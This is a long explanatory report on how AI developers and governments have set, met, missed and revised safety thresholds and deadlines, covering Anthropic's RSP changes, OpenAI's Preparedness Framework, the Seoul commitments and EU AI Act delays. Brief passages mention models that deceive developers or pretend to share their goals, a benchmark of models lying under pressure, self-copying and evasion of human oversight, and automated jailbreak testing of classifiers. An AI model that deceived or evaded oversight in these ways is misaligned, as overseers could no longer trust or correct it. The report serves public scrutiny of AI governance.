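Anthropic has rewritten the threshold that both promises to delay depend on. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the progress they make. Doubling productivity may not double progress, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers. In April 2026, Anthropic chose progress, which is harder to double.

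Anthropic's example starts with a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, giving a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

9 × 9 = 81

AI would therefore have to help produce an 81-fold gain in a year, not an 18-fold one.

In July Anthropic decided that AI could double the rate of progress without crossing the threshold, if other causes slowed progress enough to cancel the gain. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the annual gain from ninefold to threefold, but AI brings it back up to ninefold. AI has doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row (3 × 3 = 9), yet overall progress is no faster than before. The threshold is supposed to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and here progress might just continue at the same speed. The July text therefore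 also requires the rate to be double the fastest that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Alternatively, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

Anthropic's reasoning is sensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress. But under the July rule, AI could be doing half the work of advancing AI without triggering any duty to delay. METR's later estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up shows that models had come close enough to the threshold for the choice of baseline to matter. The estimate used a different baseline, so it does not show that Anthropic's models had nearly crossed the threshold.

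Anthropic also changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026, to "better track the threat model of concern". In February, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help capable teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version lowered the required damage to a level comparable with COVID-19 or worse, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But the model must now be able to stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, which is probably harder than giving significant help.

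### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, two months after reporting that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It replaced the four risk levels with two, "High" and "Critical". A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before releasing it. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it. The company must halt development of a Critical model until it has worked out what those safeguards should be. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk.

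In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI also announced a new clause that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. This is stricter than an unconditional right to match a competitor's weaker safeguards, but OpenAI decides whether it has met the conditions.

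OpenAI has acted on its "High" rating. In July 2025 it applied its biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, without definite evidence that the product had crossed the threshold. In February 2026 it treated a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "High" for cyberattacks and limited some uses to vetted customers. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had left out safeguards against the model acting on its own, which the framework appeared to require. According to a Fortune report that month, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were needed only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI settled the meaning of its rule after a model had met the condition.

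By December OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute found that its own tests supported the rating (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, 2026). OpenAI nevertheless released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public. Under the 2023 framework it could not have released a model that was still above "medium" after safeguards, or continued developing one that was still "critical". Now, when a model gets the highest rating, someone has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and the public has to rely largely on OpenAI to do that.

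Google DeepMind's original framework was the loosest of the three, and the company tightened much of it. In February 2025 it recommended a level of security for each of its capability levels and required a safety case before releasing a model that had reached certain levels. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses. But in February it had also described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said it might not adopt them unless other developers did too. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and received far more criticism, probably because its earlier promises had sounded much firmer.

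In 2025, Google DeepMind's tests gave an early warning that Gemini 2.5 Pro was approaching the company's first threshold for cyberattacks. The company said it had responded by speeding up its work on safeguards, which is what an early warning is meant to prompt.

### Which changes were quiet?

Anthropic published all its changes, so outsiders could find each one by comparing the texts, but it drew much more attention to some than to others.

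| Anthropic's change | Direction | How Anthropic presented it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024: autonomy checkpoint | Looser on autonomy, stricter on AI research | A public post about a significant update, with reasons in the changelog | Announced |
| March 2025: ASL-4 tests | Looser, alongside new thresholds | The summary on its website lists the additions and leaves out the dropped promise, which is in the changelog | Quiet |
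| 14 May 2025: insiders | Looser | A "minor revision" to a footnote | Disclosed but played down |
| 22 May 2025: ASL-3 activated | Stricter | A public post and a detailed report | Announced |
| February 2026: duty to pause | Looser on pausing, stricter on reporting | A public post giving reasons | Announced |
| February 2026: nuclear, radiological and cyber risks removed | Looser | No explanation in the policy, according to GovAI | Quiet |
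| April 2026: meaning of doubled progress | Looser than the reading it ruled out | A clarification on the website, but with "some substantive changes" in the changelog | Disclosed but played down |
| May 2026: new weapons | Mixed | One line in the changelog | Disclosed with little explanation |
| July 2026: AI progress that is steady or slowing | Looser than the reading it ruled out | A full explanation in the changelog | Disclosed openly |

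*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reproduces the October 2024 announcement, which made clear that the company had revised the whole policy. The March 2025 change was harder to notice. When Lovely asked about the promise to define ASL-4, an Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to the October revision, but Anthropic's changelog lists the decision to drop the promise under March 2025. Lovely first reported that the version history did not flag the change, and later added that a linked document comparing the texts did discuss it.

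The exclusion of insiders comes closest to quiet redefinition. Anthropic made a safeguard standard easier to meet eight days before announcing that it had met the standard, and described the edit as minor. The company may have been able to meet the older standard with temporary measures, or may simply have wanted clearer wording, so the timing does not prove that it would otherwise have broken its policy. But outsiders could not check, and Anthropic could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the number of employees affected.

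### Moving goalposts or correcting mistakes?

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want faster AI development, so they probably did not all object to the same thing.

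The commenter who doubted the jailbreak defences says Anthropic employees told them more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and dismissed the prediction that it would change the ASL-4 security standard before having to meet it. The prediction proved right. The commenter accepts that the text always allowed revisions but still regards the change as a broken promise.

Karnofsky concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally, and that the company was responsible for that impression. But he says he always saw the first RSP as a draft to improve on, and would have pushed for a far less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat every loosening as dishonourable. He wants critics to ask whether each change is good in itself. He also thinks that waiting until the last moment to make changes would have sent a worse signal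 to other companies.

His most persuasive argument is about the tests. Anthropic's staff knew that declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds could force the company to pause, at great cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. Under Version 3, staff can report a high risk without automatically stopping the company's work, so they have less reason to play the risk down. But the prospect of a pause, which created the pressure, was also supposed to make the trigger effective. Removing it makes it easier for the company to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, but also easier to do nothing about it.

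Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but liked it more after studying it. They thought Anthropic could keep its promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly. They preferred the last option. Pausing would mean falling behind other developers and, in Anthropic's view, losing its ability to do safety research. Relying on the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports. They also say that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should campaign harder for regulation.

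Some critics propose "retroactive" if-then commitments, which would take away companies' power to revise their thresholds. They ask what a careful person would have promised in 2020 if told that AI systems might one day deceive their developers or pretend to share their goals. They argue that this person would have promised to stop until researchers agreed on a remedy and developers put it in place. Since models have now shown such behaviour, the critics say, companies should act as though they had made that promise. This would prevent a company from deciding that a threshold was too strict just as its models reach it.

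People can invent whatever past promise suits their present views, and a real one from 2020 might have been badly designed. Anthropic's early trigger for self-copying was a real promise, and the company may have been right that it was set too low. But Anthropic's case doesn't depend on an imagined promise, because its 2023 RSP required it to define the ASL-4 tests before training an ASL-3 model. If Opus 4 counts as an ASL-3 model, which Anthropic accepted only as a precaution, the company would have had to finish those tests before training it. That would have been far less disruptive than a general pause, and it would have given outsiders a fixed standard for judging the later changes.

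## How well have AI companies kept promises with dates?

Sixteen AI companies promised to publish their plans for managing the severe risks of their models by 10 February 2025. That deadline was the broadest test so far of AI companies' dated promises.

### The Seoul commitments

The companies had made this promise nine months earlier, at an AI summit in Seoul. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. The signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later, and the UK government was still adding names to its list three days before the deadline.

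The table combines the companies' publication dates with METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of who had published what by about December 2025.

| Result | Original 16 signatories | Four later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Finished framework by the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Draft by the summit, final version in August 2025 | xAI | |
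| Framework by the end of March 2025 | | Nvidia |
| Related document that falls short of a framework for severe risks | IBM, Samsung | |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, Minimax |

Nine of the original sixteen signatories had published a finished framework by the deadline, but three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) had done so before the Seoul announcement. Of the other thirteen, only six met the deadline. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had no framework that METR would count.

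The deadline probably made some companies act. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had all gone more than eight months without publishing. Meta then published on 3 February, and the other two followed within a week. The deadline had no visible effect on Mistral, which is based in Paris, where the summit took place. The commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty.

Some companies that published nothing may have thought they had nothing to manage, because the text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Few people would put IBM's or Samsung's models in that group. That is a fair reason to publish a short framework, but not to skip publishing one, because the duty to publish applied to every signatory.

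#### What the frameworks left out

The signatories had also promised that each framework would set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them and give specific examples. Outsiders were supposed to be able to tell whether a model had crossed the thresholds. If a company could not keep a model's risk below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all.

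Only eight of the twelve frameworks that METR analysed in 2025 had conditions for halting development. On a strict reading, twelve of the twenty signatories therefore failed to deliver this part of the promise, because they had no framework or because theirs lacked the condition. A more generous reader might accept a promise to halt deployment alone. Three of the twelve frameworks also had no capability thresholds, but that was not necessarily a breach, since the Seoul text lets companies base thresholds on other things, such as risk estimates.

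Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen companies had not kept every part of the promise. It named both Mistral, which had published nothing, and Meta, which had published a week early. Six days before the summit, Google DeepMind published the version of its framework that made its safeguards depend partly on what other developers do. The Seoul text has no exception for competitors' actions, although it lets companies change their approach if they explain why.

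Soon after the Seoul announcement, the forum post *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* complained that people noticed which companies had safety plans but paid almost no attention to their contents. A publication deadline encourages this because checking that a document exists takes a minute, while judging it can take days. Seven reviewers graded 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 assessment of nine AI companies, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers still had to rely largely on what companies had made public, and four companies, including Mistral and xAI, did not answer the institute's survey.

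### xAI's second deadline

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published an eight-page draft on the day of the Seoul deadline. The draft applied only to future models that xAI was not yet developing. It also did not explain how the company would choose and apply safeguards, which the Seoul text required. Somebody who checked only whether a document existed on 10 February would have marked xAI as on time.

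In the draft, xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, which set a new deadline of 10 May. It missed that deadline too. The Midas Project pointed this out within days, without needing access to xAI's models or staff, and the technology press reported it.

xAI released its Grok 4 model in July, before it had a final framework. It published the framework on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline and more than six months after the one it had agreed to in Seoul.

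The final version was more specific than the draft. For example, to limit the risk of losing control of a model, xAI would release it only if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Outsiders can check a number like this, and many frameworks don't offer one. But a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would pass, and it is hard to see why anyone would consider that safe. The public could see in May that xAI was late, but judging the August document required knowing what MASK measures.

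### Anthropic's three-month test interval

Some deadlines are almost as hard for outsiders to check as capability thresholds. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in 2024, and the public learned this only because the company reviewed its own compliance and published the results.

Anthropic wrote that the extra days had let its staff improve their elicitation, and that the old policy had defined the interval ambiguously. It also concluded that it needed more flexible policies and a better way to track compliance.

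Doubling the interval from three months to six mattered far more than the delay. If capability doubles every four months, three extra days allow it to grow by less than 2 per cent. Over three months it grows by a factor of

2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

and over six months by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

so a model can get much further past a threshold before a test catches it. The new policy still required testing after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which limited the damage if Anthropic scaled up quickly.

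A longer interval between tests can still be worthwhile if it makes the tests better. Suppose a rushed test understates a model's capability by a factor of u, while a careful test measures it correctly. In the worst case, a model could reach 1.7 × u times the threshold before anyone notices with rushed tests every three months, or 2.8 times the threshold with careful tests every six months. The careful tests are safer if u is more than about 1.7. An error that large is possible if testers give a model one attempt at a task instead of ten.

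Anthropic's change was both slippage and an honest correction. The company disclosed a breach that nobody else would have found, and its reason for wanting more time was plausible. But a grace period of a week or two would have covered a three-day delay, and the company could also have hired more testers. Anthropic published no estimate of how much better the tests would be, so outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement justified three more months.

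### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

When Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026, it also began publishing its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals with target dates. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic promised to grade its progress toward them openly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained that the company was distinguishing these goals from its commitments when those were not really commitments either.

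Anthropic accepts a duty to report any missed goals in its next Risk Report, and it says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot achieve it. The table uses *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of goals it has completed or changed, and the Roadmap as of its 19 October 2026 update.

| Goal | First target date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and begin one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Reported on 2 April that it had begun two |
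| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished it on 29 March |
| Set a new goal on data or announce that there would be none | 11 May 2026 | Announced on 5 May that there would be none |
| List what extreme security would require, with costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved the date to 30 September, then reported that it had broadly succeeded |
| Publish ambitious policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Declared on 8 July that a framework dated June met the goal |
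| Build a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a particular set of weights | 30 September 2026 | Finished it and began using it on its own systems |
| Train and audit Claude in line with its published constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded the goal in July and retired it on 19 October |
| Find jailbreaks better than all its outside testers together | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |
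| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Still open |
| Investigate some cyberattacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Log all critical AI development and have AI check the records | 1 January 2027 | Still open |
| Propose ways to control the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Still open |
| Make most of a long list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Still open, with more added in October |

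Anthropic met six of the first eight goals on time, though it may have met the first a day late. It moved one and retired another. That is a good record, but four of the six required the company only to choose, write or announce something.

The jailbreak goal was harder, and Anthropic finished it almost three months early. The company built an automated system and compared it with the people it pays to find jailbreaks, using eight questions and three generations of classifiers. The system beat the best human result in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier generation, and matched it in the other. It took a day or two each time, while the people took weeks or months. Outsiders can learn far more from a deadline for a result like this than from a deadline for a report. However, Anthropic judged its own work, and it tested only its classifiers for biological weapons, although the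 goal also covered chemical weapons.

The security goal shows how a missed date can become hard to find. Ten days before the first deadline, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that staff could work on more urgent security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks, part of the plan, would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had changed its mind and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The delay may have been a sensible choice of priorities, but the archive marks the project as completed on 30 September, and readers have to look through older versions to find the original date. Anthropic also admitted that it had put little work into physical security, which the plan had included.

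The retired goal concerned Claude's constitution, the document describing how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company had promised to update the public version within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July it changed the wording so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic revises the constitution on 1 March and deploys such a model on 1 July, the public version is due on 30 May under the old wording and 29 September under the new. Anthropic disclosed the new wording and called it a clarification, but did not disclose how much later the deadline could become.

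Anthropic also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews did not already catch. That is a good reason, but Anthropic had also tested its arguments about Claude's alignment less extensively than it intended, which is a shortfall. It retired the whole goal eighteen days after the deadline and so avoided calling any of it a miss, a label that no goal in the archive has.

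Anthropic thinks its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have accomplished most of its goals by then. If they do so that early, the security improvements due in July 2027 could arrive up to six months too late, even if Anthropic meets that deadline.

### Risk Reports

The three-to-six-month schedule for Risk Reports is a firm requirement, unlike the Roadmap goals. Each report must set out what Anthropic's models can do, how the company has limited the dangers and how much risk remains. Anthropic published the first report in February 2026. Counting from 24 February, when the policy took effect, the second was due by 24 August. Anthropic published it on 14 August, so the third is due by 14 February 2027.

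Anthropic had meanwhile changed what a report must cover. Under the February policy, a report had to cover every model that was public on the day of publication. By July, it had to cover only those public on a chosen date up to 30 days earlier. The August report used the full 30 days, with a cut-off of 15 July. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* notes that this was before the release of Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic did not have to include that model. The change is practical, since nobody can write a serious assessment of a model released the day before. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and it wrote one for Claude Mythos Preview between the two scheduled reports.

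Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is the best evidence that a scheduled document can be substantial. Anthropic disclosed that it had turned its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind after reading this one. He found 186 pages of mostly new material, some of it alarming, and thought Anthropic had disclosed much of it without being obliged to.

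The report gave METR something specific to check. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July. METR had seen extensive private data, and a reader with only the public report could hardly have reached that judgement. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months after the 15 July cut-off. If capability doubled every four months, it would almost have doubled in that time.

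A review of another part of the report was less well supported. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers could not check whether the company had left something out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Anyone can confirm that the August report was on time, but someone would need the kind of access METR had for its other review to confirm that it was complete.

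### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI made a much more ambitious dated promise in July 2023. It announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that would try within four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The company also promised to dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to this work over the same period.

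Many people took this to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power, but the wording promised far less. Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 was worth 100 units of work, so the promise was worth 20. If the company used 100 units in the first year and three times as much each year after that, it would use

100 + 300 + 900 + 2,700 = 4,000 units

over the four years. The 20 units for superalignment would be half of one per cent of the total.

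The promise also had no schedule. OpenAI could have provided five units each year, or one unit in each of the first three years and seventeen in the last. If the team had received only one unit after a year, no one could have shown that the company was breaking its promise.

In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never came close to giving it the promised 20 per cent. These sources disagreed about how OpenAI was supposed to calculate that share. Their account is strong evidence that OpenAI was not giving the work the priority it had advertised, but it cannot show that OpenAI broke the promise, which still had three years to run.

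OpenAI moved some of the researchers to other teams and kept working on alignment. It could argue that the computing power used for this work counts towards the 20 per cent, just as a company under Larsen and Dean's cap could argue over which jobs count as capabilities research. Outsiders would need OpenAI's records to check.

The company could have avoided most of this uncertainty by publishing the original amount of computing power, defining what counted as superalignment work and reporting the total each year. Without that information, outsiders probably won't be able to judge the promise any better when the four years end in July 2027 than they could when the team closed.

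## How have governments used dates and thresholds for AI?

Governments have mostly used dates to decide when an AI law starts and thresholds to decide which companies or models it covers. A deadline in a law binds companies until the legislature changes it, whereas an AI company that misses its own deadline risks little more than criticism. In November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, tried to replace two of these start dates with a trigger, but the European Parliament and the member states both rejected the idea.

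### The AI Act's original timetable

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others according to their risk. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, mark exams or help decide who gets a loan. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible.

The *EU AI Act* (2024) entered into force on 1 August 2024, but under Article 113 its duties start in stages. Its bans applied from 2 February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, applied from 2 August 2025. Most other duties, including those for high-risk uses, would apply from 2 August 2026. AI in products that already needed safety checks, such as medical devices and toys, had until 2 August 2027.

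Both 2025 dates held. The rules for models had little force in their first year, though, because the Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026.

The high-risk duties depended on work by other bodies. The Act sets requirements for AI systems, and technical standards explain how to meet them. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. The Commission had asked Europe's standards organisations to finish by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The Commission then missed its own deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and many member states were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the law. None of these bodies faced a fine for being late, but a company that broke the high-risk rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

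### The Commission's trigger

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Euronews (2025) reported that it did so because member states had made slow progress and companies needed time to adapt to complex rules.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a negotiating document that sets each institution's text side by side, shows how the trigger would have worked. The Commission would issue a decision once companies had enough support to comply. The duties for high-risk uses would start 6 months after the decision, and those for AI in regulated products 12 months after it. If the decision came late or never, the duties would start anyway on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. With D as the date of the decision, high-risk uses would come under the law at

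min(D + 6 months, 2 December 2027)

This combines a trigger, a waiting period and a backstop date. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have affected high-risk uses, because the backstop date would have arrived before the waiting period ended.

Unlike the triggers in companies' safety frameworks, which respond to danger, this one depended on whether companies had the help they needed. That made some sense, since a company can waste a lot of money guessing what a missing standard will require. But the Commission would have judged whether its own guidelines and the standards it had ordered were good enough. The support "may include" standards, other specifications or guidelines, so the Commission could have acted on thin guidelines alone or waited for every standard. Companies also send experts to the committees that write the standards, and a company that wanted more time would have had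 a reason to let that work run late. The backstop limited how much time anyone could gain this way.

### Why Parliament and the member states chose dates

Several governments disliked the uncertainty. In comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026), where the member states negotiate, Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Finland wanted companies and public bodies to have enough notice well before August 2026. The Council settled on fixed dates in its position of 13 March 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026).

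Two parliamentary committees also backed fixed dates five days later, by 101 votes to 9. The European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence* gives the reason as "predictability and legal certainty". Arba Kokalari, one of the two members leading the work, said companies needed to know whether they were high-risk. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* describes businesses as "in limbo" under the Commission's plan. The full Parliament backed fixed dates on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

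Both institutions chose the Commission's backstop dates as the new dates. Out-Law, a legal news service, notes that the duties could have started earlier under the original plan. The table shows how much time this choice could give suppliers of high-risk systems, depending on when the Commission would have made its decision.

| Date of the decision | Start under the Commission's plan | Extra delay from the fixed date |
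|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2026 | 2 April 2027 | 8 months |
| 2 March 2027 | 2 September 2027 | 3 months |
| 2 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 | None |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | None |

The fixed date is never earlier than the trigger would have been, so it may delay protection for the public. It does give companies valuable certainty about the deadline. Under the trigger, the decision would have given only six months' notice, so a company that needed a year to prepare would have had to start before it knew the deadline. Lawmakers could also have solved that problem by lengthening the notice to a year or choosing an earlier fixed date.

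Some in industry wanted the delay for another reason, which was to give lawmakers time to examine whether the Act worked at all. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) urged them to postpone the duties quickly and then carry out this review free of "artificial time pressure". A postponement can therefore also give opponents time to seek a weaker law.

### The dates that now apply

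The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) says the regulation did not change the existing bans, the rules for general-purpose models or most of the transparency duties.

| Duty | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
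| Rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
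| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Machinery is an exception in the last row. The Commission must write separate rules for it, which should apply by the same date.

The 16-month delay to the high-risk duties also increases the number of exempt systems, because the law largely exempts those already on the market when the duties begin. A company that first sells a tool for screening job applicants on 1 December 2027 can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. If the company first sells the tool a day later, the duties apply at once. Companies therefore have a reason to launch just before the deadline. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Developers update most AI software often, so how long other systems stay exempt depends largely on what regulators count as a significant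 change.

Parliament and the Council also tried to prevent a repeat of the late standards. A recital, part of the law's explanatory introduction, calls on the Commission to have support for companies ready "in due time", but doesn't set a date. Some of the support does have a deadline. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after selling them. The original Act required a template for this by February 2026, and Parliament had asked for one by February 2027. Even if the Commission meets its deadline, companies will have only three months to use the guidance before the first high-risk duties start.

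### What it took to move the date

Parliament and the Council had to agree on the same text, and their first attempt failed in April, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal early on 7 May. The committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard with a single edit, whereas the EU change took 250 days from the Commission's proposal to its entry into force, and anyone could read the proposal, the competing positions and the vote totals.

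The old date would have applied if the talks had failed again, which gave some leverage to members of Parliament who cared about other issues. Michael McNamara, who led the work with Kokalari, welcomed a compromise that combined the delay with a ban on apps that create fake nude images. But the approaching deadline also pressed lawmakers to accept a delay, because the rules would otherwise be enforced before companies had the standards they needed to comply.

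### Colorado, California and New York

Colorado's legislature has pushed back the start date of its AI law twice. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024, and it was due to start on 1 February 2026. It aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Polis had doubts about the law from the beginning and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They failed to agree on changes in the spring of 2025 and again at a special session that August, so they moved the start to 30 June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a narrower one that starts on 1 January 2027.

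Colorado delayed the deadline by 11 months in total and also reduced the duties. It passed the first postponement in only a few days, so public procedure doesn't always make a date hard to move. But the procedure did ensure that companies and campaigners knew about the change months before the deadline.

California's SB 53 took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. It mainly requires developers of the most powerful models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. The largest developers already had frameworks, and compliance did not depend on a standards committee finishing its work. The law's on-time start is therefore weak evidence that a legal date would hold for a more demanding duty.

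SB 53 also uses thresholds. Its stricter duties apply only to developers that meet the training compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue can be measured more reliably than capability, but it is a weak indicator of danger. For example, a hypothetical developer that earned $100 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not face the stricter duties until 2028, even if it released the world's most capable model in January 2027.

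SB 53 also sets deadlines that start from an event. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for reporting.

New York changed its law's start date before the law took effect. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after the governor signed it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments, which moved the start from March 2026 to 1 January 2027. The amendments also adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. The original had covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, which could include a company with little revenue.

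### International pledges and calls

In Seoul on 22 May 2024, a day after AI companies promised to publish their frameworks, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. They wanted proposals ready to consider before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Their examples of dangerous abilities included helping people make chemical or biological weapons and evading human oversight.

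The Paris summit produced no shared thresholds. Its main declaration was about making AI inclusive and sustainable, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. The governments' promise at Seoul had been easy to keep, since officials could say they had worked on proposals without adopting any. Companies did better with the same deadline, perhaps because each could publish its own document without anyone else's agreement.

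In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to ban certain AI behaviors and uses, with strong enforcement. A red line could work as a trigger, for instance by requiring a developer to shut down any system that copies itself without permission. Governments had not reached such an agreement by early December 2026. Like the 2023 pause letter, the call set a deadline for people who had never accepted it, so missing it would break no promise.

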